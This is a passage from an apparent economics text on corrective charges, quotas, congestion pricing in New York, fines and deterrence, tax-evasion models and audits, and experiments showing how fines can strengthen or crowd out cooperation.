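If the other four people use 80 units between them, someone who uses x units gains x(40 − x), which is highest when x is 20. So when each of the five uses 20 units, nobody can gain more by changing only their own use. Total use is then 100 units, each unit yields 20, and each person gains 400.

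If five people use X units of a shared resource in total, and each unit yields 120 − X, the group gains X(120 − X). This is highest when X is 60, with each person using 12 units that yield 60 apiece and gaining 720. But this isn't an equilibrium, because someone who uses a thirteenth unit gets 13 × 59 = 767, which is 47 more. The other four then lose 12 each, or 48 in total.

A charge of 48 per unit makes the thirteenth unit not worth using. If the other four people use 48 units in total and the charge is *t*, the fifth gains x(72 − t − x) from using x units. This gain is highest when x = (72 − t)/2, which equals 12 when *t* is 48. The charge equals the harm that one more unit does to the other users. Economists call such a *corrective charge* a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in 1920.

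The authority has to base the charge on the harm at the level of use it wants, not at the current level. Currently, each person uses 20 units, and one more unit costs the others 80. A charge of 80 would cut total use to about 33, well below the best level.

With more users, the uncontrolled outcome gets closer to Hardin's ruin. If 59 people shared the same resource without a charge, each would use 2 units and gain 4. Their total gain would be 236, compared with 2,000 for the original five users and a maximum of 3,600.

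### What happens to the revenue

The charge produces the best level of use, but the five users have good reason to oppose it. Each now pays 576 and keeps 144, down from 400 before the charge. The authority collects 2,880, and the users are better off than before only if the authority returns enough of it to them.

| | Units used by each | Gain before the charge | Charge paid | Refund | Final gain |
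|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No charge** | 20 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| **Charge of 48, no refund** | 12 | 720 | 576 | 0 | 144 |
| **Fixed refund of 576** | 12 | 720 | 576 | 576 | 720 |
| **Refund of each user's own payments** | 20 | 400 | 960 | 960 | 400 |
| **Equal split of the revenue** | 13.6 | 707.2 | 652.8 | 652.8 | 707.2 |

If people get back whatever they paid, the charge has no effect and they go back to using 20 units. Splitting the revenue equally also weakens the charge, as it weakened the fines in the three-person example. Each unit then costs a user 38.4 instead of 48, and the authority would have to charge 60 to correct for this. A fixed refund avoids the problem, but the authority has to predict the revenue.

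### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

The authority could instead give each user a quota of 12 units. The result is the same, and each user keeps 720 without any refund. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, began from this equivalence. He argued that "exactly the same information is needed" to choose the right price as the right quantity, and rejected the common view that prices need less. In the example, the authority has to know how quickly the yield falls as use rises to set either the charge of 48 or the quota of 12.

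A quota has a further drawback if users differ, because the authority has to know how much each user should get. Tradable permits avoid this problem, because the authority sets the total and people who value their permits least sell them to those who value them more. Users do much better if the authority gives the permits away than if it sells them. A permit to use a unit that yields 60 is worth up to 60 to a bidder, so an auction could leave the five users with no net gain.

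Charges and quotas are no longer equivalent when the authority is unsure how much users value the resource. Suppose the 120 in the formula is instead 90 in poor years and 150 in good ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Users know which kind of year it is, but the authority doesn't.

| | Poor year | Good year |
|---|---|---|
| **Best total use** | 45 | 75 |
| **Total use with a charge of 48** | 35 | 85 |
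| **Total use with a quota of 60** | 60 | 60 |
| **Gain lost with the charge** | 100 | 100 |
| **Gain lost with the quota** | 225 | 225 |

In this example, the charge makes users respond too strongly, which is a smaller mistake than preventing any response, as the quota does. Weitzman derived a rule for choosing between the two, which he restates in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018). A charge is better when the harm to others from one more unit changes more slowly with total use than the unit's value to the user does. That is the case here, because each extra unit of total use raises the harm of the next unit by 0.8 and lowers its value by 1.2. Weitzman concludes that a charge is also better for carbon dioxide over periods of five to ten years. The damage comes from the stock already in the air, and a few years of emissions add little to it, so the harm from one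 more tonne hardly changes.

Suppose the resource collapses if total use ever exceeds 70. The charge of 48 would destroy it in the first good year. A charge of 66 would keep use down to 70 in good years but reduce it to 20 in poor ones, and the average gain would be 3,500, compared with 3,600 under the quota. Weitzman gives the similar example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Offering a price per flight and waiting to see how many planes turn up would be reckless.

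An authority can also combine a charge with a cap. A charge of 48 and a cap of 70 give an average gain of about 3,760, more than either gives alone.

A charge is no use if the authority can't measure what it is charging for, and this practical problem can outweigh the other considerations. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where the pollution seeping into the ground is hard to measure but an inspector can see whether the required equipment is installed.

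### New York's congestion charge

On January 5, 2025, New York became the first American city to charge drivers for entering its centre. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) counts five earlier schemes of this size, in Singapore, London, Stockholm, Milan and Gothenburg. New York's zone covers Manhattan south of 60th Street, except the highways along its two shores.

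Under New York City's congestion pricing program, drivers pay $9 a day to enter the zone by car between 5 am and 9 pm on weekdays or 9 am and 9 pm at weekends, and a quarter of that at night. The peak rate for trucks and buses is $14.40 to $21.60, depending on size, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip, and passengers of app-based cars such as Ubers pay $1.50. The car toll was originally set at $15, but Governor Kathy Hochul halted the program weeks before its planned 2024 launch and later revived it at the lower rate. The toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles*.

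The number of vehicles entering the zone has clearly fallen. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and the city's subways and buses, puts the first-year reduction at 27 million vehicles, or 11%. That figure depends on an estimate of how many would have entered without the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) made a firmer comparison using counts from the same cameras, and found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier, so drivers don't seem to be returning. Together, the two figures imply a fall of about 14%, close to the 15% drop in traffic that the MTA was reporting by November 2026, according to Nessen's *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (2026).

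It is less clear how much faster the remaining traffic moves. The MTA reports that weekday speeds in the zone rose by 4% in the first year, and that morning rush-hour speeds at the crossings into and out of it rose by an average of 23%. But the city's speed indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the toll. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimated this from Google Maps data, using other cities for comparison, and found that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. This is probably the best estimate, although no other city is a very close match for New York.

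Cook and colleagues also found that traffic sped up on roads outside the zone that drivers use to reach it. Most trips on those roads are toll-free. An earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from the revenue. In the five-user example, everyone paid and so was worse off until the refund arrived, whereas many people in New York save a little time without paying.

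Some of the other benefits that officials advertise look doubtful. The MTA cites a Cornell University study in which fine-particle pollution in the zone fell by 22%, but Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality. Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*, describes a city report in which virtually none of the changes in pollution were statistically significant. Hochul also pointed to a booming Manhattan economy, but Cook and colleagues found little effect on consumer spending or the number of visitors.

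The toll had raised $518 million after costs by November 2025, and the MTA expected more than $550 million for the full year, above the target of $500 million. The MTA is using the money to support $15 billion of investment in public transport, including new trains, signals and station lifts. In the example's terms, this is a refund that doesn't depend on what anyone paid, so it leaves the incentive intact. But it mainly benefits subway riders, and a driver who never takes the subway may feel like a user in the example who is left with 144.

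The toll only roughly matches the harm that each vehicle does. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, point out that a commuter who drives in and out pays six times as much per trip as a taxi passenger ($4.50 compared with $0.75 at current rates). Private cars and motorcycles make up only about 35% of traffic inside the zone, while taxis and app-based cars account for 52%. SparkyData's counts fit this criticism. In 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7% from the year before, while entries by taxis and app-based cars rose 2%.

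An exact charge would have to vary with the street, the hour and the weather, and the city would have to track every car. State law also forbids charging a passenger vehicle more than once a day for entering. Ostrovsky and Yang therefore propose keeping the daily toll for private cars and charging commercial vehicles by the trip or the mile at busy times. Because this would hurt the owners of taxi licences, Ostrovsky and Yang suggest compensating the owners with fixed payments. They prefer this to exempting taxis from the charge, which would draw passengers from app-based cars into taxis and leave the streets just as full.

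The toll has been in litigation for most of its existence. In February 2025, President Donald Trump's administration withdrew the previous administration's approval and ordered New York to end the toll. New York refused, and the MTA sued. Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA in March 2026, and the federal government appealed in June. According to Colon (2026), in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, the government argues mainly that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in a different court, and that a federal agency can revoke an approval when its priorities change.

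On November 18, 2026, while that appeal was pending, the same federal transport department offered large cities $100 million in grants to reduce traffic and listed congestion pricing as an eligible scheme. Two days later, the MTA's lawyer wrote to the appeals court that it was hard to see which priorities had changed. The department has since deleted the reference to congestion pricing from its online announcement. By law it has to let cities apply for such grants, though it doesn't have to award any. *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026) reports that the appeal was still undecided on November 30 and that the MTA has defeated nine other lawsuits, two of them in New Jersey.

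Suburban opponents have also failed to stop the toll. In July 2026, a federal appeals court rejected two counties' claims that it is discriminatory and restricts the right to travel, as reported in Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. The toll doesn't quite fit Hardin's phrase, because New York's legislature authorised it in 2019 and drivers from New Jersey, who also pay it, have no vote there.

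### Quotas for fish

Fisheries usually limit the catch instead of charging for it, and the effect depends on how the authority divides the limit. In Alaska's halibut fishery before 1995, managers set a total for the year and closed the season when they expected boats to reach it. No boat had its own share, so each raced to catch as much as possible before the others did. By the early 1990s, the season on the main grounds had shrunk to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each, and crews went out even in dangerous weather.

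In 1995 the managers gave boat owners tradable shares of the total catch limit. Someone with 1% of the shares in an area could land 1% of its limit at any time in the season, which now lasted about eight months. Owners received their shares free, in proportion to their catches in earlier years. Nobody could change those past catches, so this gave no one a reason to fish harder. But crew members and newcomers had to buy theirs.

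Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a later result of Weitzman's that favours a fee over a quota when the size of the fish stock is uncertain, even for a resource that can collapse. Suppose a quota allows boats to catch 60,000 tonnes. If the sea holds 100,000 tonnes, 40,000 are left to breed, but if it holds only 70,000, just 10,000 are left. If the authority instead charges a fee on each tonne landed, boats stop fishing when another tonne would cost more to catch than it earns after the fee, because fish become more expensive to catch as they get scarcer. If the fee is set so that this happens when 40,000 tonnes remain, boats leave 40,000 tonnes in the sea in both cases.

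This assumes that the authority knows how the cost of fishing rises as the stock falls, and that fish prices don't jump. Even where both assumptions hold, it is hard to persuade fishers to accept a fee, because they pay it every time they land a catch, whereas the halibut owners got their quotas for free.

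## Setting fines when only some free riders are caught

A landing fee and a fishing quota both depend on knowing what each boat brings ashore, and some skippers will unload part of their catch where nobody is counting. Most authorities detect only some free riders, so a fine that would work if they detected everyone may be too small.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending the same time and money on something else. In his theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. One of those costs is the *expected penalty*, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

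In the three-person example, a fine above 10 points is enough to deter free riding if the authority catches every free rider. If it catches each one with probability *p*, the fine has to exceed 10/*p*, which is 20 points if it catches one in two and 100 if it catches one in ten.

No player in the game has 100 points. A lone free rider ends with 40, and if all three free ride, each ends with 20. Suppose the authority catches each free rider with probability *p* and takes everything they have. When the other two contribute, free riding yields 40 × (1 − *p*) on average and contributing yields 30, so the threat deters free riding if *p* is above a quarter. When the other two free ride, free riding yields 20 × (1 − *p*) on average and contributing yields 10, so deterrence requires *p* to be above a half. Between a quarter and a half, the players are in an assurance game, where either full contribution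 or universal free riding can last. Below a quarter, a self-interested player free rides whatever the others do, and the authority can't raise the fine because it already takes everything.

### Fining the wrong people

Authorities also fine people who did contribute. If they fine free riders with probability *p* and contributors with probability *q*, then contributing lowers the chance of a fine only by the difference between the two. The fine F therefore has to satisfy

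F × (p − q) > 10.

| Free riders fined (p) | Contributors fined (q) | Fine must exceed | Contributor's average loss at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1% | 250 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 50 | 20 |

If *p* and *q* are equal, no fine works, because people pay just as often when they contribute as when they don't.

The last row uses the 40% error rate from the experiment by Duell and colleagues. If players could afford a fine of 50, all three would contribute and earn 30 points each, but they would then lose an average of 20 each to wrongful fines. Unless the fines were returned to them, they would end with 10 points each, half of what they would have had with no fines and no contributions.

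Checking people less often leaves a contributor's average loss unchanged if *p* and *q* fall in proportion and the fine rises to compensate, but it concentrates the losses on fewer contributors. With the fine of 25, one contributor in ten loses 25 points, whereas with the fine of 250, one in a hundred loses 250.

### Rare checks and very large fines

It costs money to catch people, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the treasury. Becker wrote society's total loss from offences as

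loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O.

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the net harm they do, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and *f* is the punishment. The factor *b* is the loss to society from each unit of punishment. It is roughly zero for a fine and above 1 for imprisonment, because others pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

If offenders care only about their average gain or loss, the number of offences depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the fine (*p* × *f*). An authority can then halve the chance of detection and double the fine, which leaves the number of offences unchanged while reducing spending on detection. It can repeat this indefinitely. Becker concluded that under these assumptions the best policy is a chance of detection close to zero and a fine large enough to make up for it.

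Suppose checking what one of the three players contributed costs 4 points. Checking everyone uses up 12 of the 30 points that full contribution adds to the group's total. Checking one player at random costs 4 points and deters free riding just as well if the fine exceeds 30. Checking one random player every tenth round costs only 0.4 points a round on average, but the fine then has to exceed 300.

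A smaller fine is enough to deter people who dislike risk, because a small chance of a large loss worries them more than losing the average amount for certain. For example, if a player's satisfaction rises with the square root of their points and the other two players contribute, a one-in-three chance of losing about 26 points is enough to deter that player from free riding. For someone indifferent to risk, the fine would have to be 30 points.

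Actual offenders may be different. Judges commonly believe that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment, and Becker cites early studies of seven felonies that mostly agreed. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk. The argument for rare, enormous fines then fails, because replacing certainty with severity would lead to more offences. (Another possibility is that offenders have only a vague idea of the penalties.)

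The most obvious objection to very large fines is that people may not have enough money to pay them. An authority can collect part of a fine from future earnings, but beyond that it has to use a penalty like prison, which costs society far more than a fine does.

Severe penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the sentence seems too harsh. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but executions for them were rare.

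Large fines that are rarely imposed can also affect innocent people. Block and Sidak argue in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that society shouldn't rely on extreme penalties it rarely enforces, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake ordinary competition for price-fixing. An honest firm that fears ruin may avoid useful practices that could look suspicious, just as an honest taxpayer may give up a legitimate deduction. In a later lecture, Becker himself said the state should take into account the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

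If small offences already carry the maximum penalty, larger ones also can't be punished any more heavily, so, as with any flat fine, people who break the rule at all may as well break it completely. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) discuss this as *marginal deterrence* in *law, public enforcement of*. A charge per point withheld avoids the problem here too, but it has to be higher than if every free rider were caught. If the authority catches one free rider in four, a charge of just over 2 points for each point withheld is enough to deter. The fine is then a little over 10 points for withholding 5, and a little over 40 for withholding everything. Similarly, the penalties for destroying records or threatening an inspector have to be well above the penalty for the original offence, or offenders will do these things to avoid being caught.

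Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, points out that deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth, even for acts that society would like to eliminate, such as tax evasion.

### The tax evader's gamble

In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax. In their model, a taxpayer earns W, declares X and pays tax at rate *t* on the declared part. With probability *p*, the authority audits the taxpayer, finds the rest and charges a penalty rate θ on it in place of the tax. The taxpayer chooses how much to declare so as to maximise

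(1 − p) × U(W − tX) + p × U(W − tX − θ(W − X)),

where U measures how much the taxpayer values the money left over. The first term covers the case without an audit and the second the case with one.

Hiding one unit of income saves *t* in tax and carries an expected penalty of *p*θ, so a self-interested taxpayer hides some income whenever *p*θ is less than *t*. Even taxpayers who dislike risk do this, because the risk from hiding a very small amount is negligible, but their dislike of risk limits how much they hide.

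If the tax rate is 30% and the penalty is 60% of undeclared income, hiding some income pays as long as the chance of an audit is below 50%. If the tax rate rises to 40% and the penalty stays the same, the threshold rises to 67%. Higher taxes therefore make evasion more attractive in this version of the model, although they also leave people poorer and perhaps more cautious.

Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many countries base the penalty on the tax evaded, not on the income hidden. Suppose someone who is caught has to pay the missing tax plus a fine of *s* for each unit of it. Evading one unit of tax gains 1 if the authority doesn't notice and loses *s* if it does, so evasion pays on average if

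p × (1 + s) < 1.

In the corrected model, a higher tax rate increases the gain from evasion and the fine in the same proportion, so it does not change the gain relative to the fine. But it leaves people with less money after tax, and people with less money usually take smaller risks. The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that higher tax rates reduce evasion.

With realistic numbers, the model predicts that people will evade a great deal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. It also reports processing almost 162.8 million individual returns that year, so it audited at most about 0.3% of them. The US penalty for civil tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. With a 0.3% chance of an audit, someone who evades a dollar of tax gains 99.5 cents on average. To make evasion unprofitable, the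 IRS would have to audit more than 57% of taxpayers or impose a fine of more than 330 times the tax evaded.

Ordinary caution doesn't explain the gap. Models of people who dislike risk commonly assume that they value money logarithmically. With the 75% fine, such a person who earns 100 and owes 30 in tax would evade all of the tax if the chance of an audit was below about 39%, and part of it if the chance was between about 39% and 57%.

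### Why people pay most of their tax

Americans pay most of the federal tax they owe. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* puts unpaid federal tax at $696 billion a year, about 13% of the more than $5.3 trillion that the IRS collected in fiscal 2025. Much of the explanation is that the audit rate understates the chance of being caught, so it is the wrong number to use in the formula. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority, and banks report each saver's interest. A computer can compare these reports with millions of tax returns, so someone who hides a salary is almost certain to be found out even without an audit.

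Employers have their own reason to report wages, because they can deduct them from taxable profit. A small firm and its workers can still agree to use cash, but the arrangement is harder to keep secret the more people know about it. A plumber paid in cash by a householder is much less likely to be caught, because householders seldom report such payments and usually can't deduct them.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested this explanation with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had evaded tax on 0.3% of income reported by third parties, but on 37% of self-reported income. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that people hid about 2% of income overall.

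The tax-evasion model predicts roughly this pattern when detection is nearly certain for some income and unlikely for the rest. The true evasion rate for self-reported income may be higher than 37%, since even a thorough audit can miss cash. Still, people declared much of the income they could probably have hidden, so either they overestimated the risk of being caught or they had some reason other than fear of a penalty to declare it.

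The second stage of the experiment showed that the perceived risk of an audit matters. Taxpayers who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year, presumably because they now thought another audit more likely. Letters from the authority warning randomly chosen taxpayers of a possible audit also increased self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability.

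Kleven and colleagues also found that higher marginal tax rates slightly increased evasion, contrary to Yitzhaki's prediction. But the effect was small, and whether third parties reported the income mattered far more. NBER's summary of the findings, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to this reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

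A government that wants less evasion may therefore do better to extend third-party reporting than to increase fines. The IRS even uses these reports to identify some people who file no tax return, prepare returns for them, and charge them tax, interest and penalties.

### A church tax that nobody enforced

The Danish experiment can't show how much people would pay if they had no reason to fear an audit. *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studies a case close to that, a local church tax in Germany. Church members legally owed the tax, but it was well known that the church had never enforced it. The church also encouraged members to donate by paying more than they owed. The researchers used government tax records to work out what each person should have paid.

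Roughly one person in five paid at least the full amount. In the tax-evasion model, nobody would have paid anything, so people have other motives. Dwenger and colleagues think a sense of duty to obey the law may account for a significant part of these payments. But most people evaded the tax when it was safe, so a government that relied on duty alone would collect far less than it was owed.

The researchers then threatened some people with enforcement and offered others rewards, choosing them at random. Enforcement brought in more money from people who had been evading, and they found no sign that the incentives weakened the motives of people who would have paid anyway. An earlier version of the study, by Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), explains the results with a model that adds Andreoni's warm glow to the evader's gamble.

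The sums were small, and people may feel differently about a church than about a national treasury. Someone who would skip a minor church payment might not lie about a year's income, and someone who resents the government might gladly pay a church. The study is better evidence that both motives exist than of how much income tax people would pay without audits.

### What an extra audit brings in

Even if most tax is paid without an audit, a government still has to decide how many audits to carry out. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent estimates of what audits bring in, using internal IRS accounts and records of individual audits for tax years 2010 to 2014. Each dollar spent on audits initially brought in an average of $2.17. Richer taxpayers cost more to audit but paid enough extra tax to make up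 for it. Audits of people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income initially brought in $3.20 per dollar spent.

The average return doesn't show what a government would gain from one more audit, because the IRS might already have audited the most promising cases. The IRS carried out 40% fewer audits for tax year 2014 than for 2010, which let the researchers estimate the value of the lost audits. They found that extra audits returned more per dollar than the average audit. Revenue per audit changed little as the number of audits fell, and one more audit cost less than the average audit because some expenses don't depend on the number of audits.

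The largest gain from an audit comes in later years. Some of the audits were random, so Boning and colleagues could compare the later tax payments of audited people with those of similar people who weren't audited. The audited people paid more, and the extra came to at least three times what the audit itself had raised. Including this, an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, and one spent auditing people with below-median incomes brings in $5.

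These figures leave out people who pay more after hearing about somebody else's audit, so the full return may be higher. But tax revenue isn't a net gain to society, since somebody has to pay it. If a government spends $1 to collect $12, it has $11 left and taxpayers are $12 poorer, so each dollar it can use costs them about $1.09. If it spends $1 to collect $5, each usable dollar costs them $1.25. In the earlier example, raising the tax rate cost about 1.18 per unit raised. On those numbers, a government should audit more rich people before it raises the tax rate, but not more people on low incomes.

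This comparison doesn't count the time and accountants' fees that people, including honest ones, spend on audits, or the unfairness of letting evaders shift their share of taxes onto others. Boning and colleagues made a fuller comparison and concluded that audits reduce welfare less than other ways of raising the same revenue.

### Cuts at the IRS since 2025

The United States has since cut its auditing staff. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 people, about 30% of the IRS workforce, left the agency or accepted an offer to leave, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. They included about a third of the revenue agents, who examine the financial records of individuals and businesses. Audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal 2024 to 17,517 by January 10, 2026, according to CFO Brew.

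The agency also began about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, than in the year before. The division that covers small businesses and the self-employed, which usually brings in the largest share of enforcement revenue, began no new audits from March until the end of the fiscal year. These figures come from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, as reported in The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The Danish results suggest that stopping these audits is particularly costly, because self-employed people report much of their own income.

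Revenue from audits fell 35%, from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025. That drop probably overstates the effect of the cuts by then, because 2024 was an unusually good year. According to the Journal of Accountancy, audit revenue had risen 41% that year, which implies about $7.1 billion in 2023. The 2025 figure was only about 8% lower than that. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000, among the most profitable in Boning's estimates, fell 27%.

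Revenue from all forms of enforcement fell much less, from a record $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, because most of it comes from collecting debts taxpayers already owe. It may have recovered since. Treasury officials told Reuters that it rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

Total tax collections kept growing, rising nearly 5% to a record $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in Collections and Faster Refunds* (2026). This growth is weak evidence about the effect of the cuts, because the $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue was less than a tenth of 1% of all the tax collected, and even modest growth in wages and profits would hide it.

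The larger losses, if they come, will take longer to appear. Audits often take years, so much of the money collected in 2025 came from audits that began before the cuts, and most of the money from audits the IRS didn't start would have come in later. If Boning and colleagues are right about deterrence, every $1 billion the IRS loses by canceling audits will eventually lead to the loss of at least another $3 billion, because people it would have audited will keep underpaying.

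## How people respond to being fined

In Becker's theory, a fine changes behaviour only by making free riding more expensive. But the Germans who paid a church tax that nobody enforced had some other reason to pay, and a fine could strengthen or weaken such reasons. People may expect others to contribute more once there is a fine, which encourages conditional cooperators. They may also start to think they are allowed to free ride if they pay the fine. A *mild penalty*, one too small or too unlikely to deter a selfish person, could therefore work much better or much worse than its size suggests.

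### The same game with three fines

Tyran and Feld tested this in their three-person game. The rule was to contribute all 20 points, and anyone who gave less paid a fine of 0, 4 or 14 points, depending on the version. The threshold for deterrence is 10 points, so the 4-point fine was mild and the 14-point fine was a deterrent. The players were 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. They played each version once, anonymously, and learned no results until the end, so they couldn't build a reputation or react to what others had done.

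The experimenters imposed the fines on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted in their groups of three, first on whether to have the fine of 4 and then on the fine of 14. The table shows what share of their points the students contributed.

| | Fine of 4 | Fine of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **The experimenters impose the fine** | 38% | 93% |
| **The group votes for the fine** | 64% | 96% |
| **The group votes against it, so there is no fine** | 22% | 15% |

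Students contributed 30% when there was neither a fine nor a vote. The imposed fine of 14 almost eliminated free riding, while the effect of the imposed fine of 4 was small enough to be due to chance. The fine of 4 also left players worse off on average. The extra contributions raised average earnings by 0.8 points, but 64% of players paid the fine, which lowered average earnings by 2.6 points.

Half the students voted for the mild fine, although a selfish player would vote against it, expecting everyone to free ride anyway and lose 4 points each. Where the fine passed, 58% of players gave all their points to the public good.

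### What people learn from a vote

Tyran and Feld think people take a vote for the fine as a sign that the voter intends to comply. They asked players to guess what their partners would give and paid them for correct guesses. Players expected their partners to give about 25% of the full contribution if neither had voted for the mild fine, and about 95% if both had. Players who expected more from others also gave more.

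The outcome of the vote seems to have changed how much people gave, whichever way they had voted. Supporters of the mild fine gave 62% in groups that adopted it and 17% in groups that rejected it, while opponents gave 68% and 23%. The experimenters had formed the groups at random, and how people voted made little difference to how much they gave, so the difference between groups probably wasn't due to more cooperative people being in the groups that adopted the fine.

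Opponents of the fine may have had especially good reason to trust their partners. In a group of three, a player who votes against a fine and loses can infer that both of the others voted for it. Someone who loses a national referendum by 51% to 49% learns much less about their neighbours. Tyran and Feld also expect the effect to depend on the size of the majority. Their result comes from only 36 players who made choices under a mild fine that their group had adopted. These players played only once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last.

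Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Tyran and Feld cite Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in South India. Where farmers said that most of them had helped to make the rules, they maintained the canals better and had a higher opinion of one another's compliance. However, farmers who already cooperate well may find it easier to make rules together.

### A fine for late parents

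*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that a fine can backfire. The researchers studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 pm. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. After recording late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers randomly chose six centres to introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels per child, and the owner kept the money. The fine lasted 12 weeks, and the researchers recorded late arrivals for another four weeks after it ended.

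Averaging the figures for each centre gives the following number of late arrivals per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without one** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

At the childcare centres that fined parents for picking up their children late, lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Even then, parents were late for only about one pick-up in nine.

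A reader commenting on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) objects that lateness varied a lot within some centres and that four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal. At one centre, the first four weekly counts were 10, 3, 14 and 9. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but chance probably doesn't explain its direction. Lateness increased more in each of the six centres with a fine than in any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, a random choice of six centres out of ten would produce that pattern once in 210 times.

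Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first, which doesn't involve morality, is that the fine showed parents how lenient the centre was. The contract didn't cover lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. Once the centre announced a small fine, they concluded that nothing worse would happen. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the centre dropped the fine, since parents still knew the owner was lenient.

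The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a favour and didn't want to take advantage of it. The fine made the extra time seem like a service they could buy, so they no longer felt guilty. Economists call this *crowding out of motives*, the weakening of a sense of duty when a fine or payment is attached to an act. Taxes can also crowd out gifts, but that can happen even if nobody's motives change. The favour explanation accounts for lateness staying high only if parents still saw the extra time as a service after it became free again.

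The researchers couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that the original study had only weekly figures for each centre. These figures can't show whether many parents started coming late occasionally or a few did so all the time.

### Testing whether a fine becomes a price

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tried to isolate the change in motives. Participants agreed to do a task and received their pay in advance. Anyone who then refused to do it kept the pay but left a partner with extra work. Some participants could refuse for free, while others had to pay the partner either a small sum or one proportional to the extra work.

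Average performance was the same in all three cases, but participants responded in opposite ways. Selfish participants did more of the work when refusing cost them money, while participants who cared more about others did less. A payment to the experimenter instead of the partner made the second group more likely to do the work. A payment to the partner looks like compensation, so people may feel that it makes up for refusing. This fits the second explanation of the day-care result, because the parents in Haifa paid the business whose staff they had kept waiting.

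Other evidence suggests that such backfiring is far from universal. In an online survey about a similar, imaginary day-care centre, people said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and as often as before once the fine ended. The survey also found very little sign of the change in motives, though what people say about an imaginary day-care centre is weaker evidence than what parents do at a real one.

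### Firewood in Colombia

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) reports an experiment with 112 people in rural Colombia who depended on local forests. In groups of eight, each person chose how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more wood earned them more but caused erosion that polluted everyone's water. If the other seven members each chose two months, someone who chose eight months instead of three earned 776 pesos instead of 652, but cost each of the others 71 pesos.

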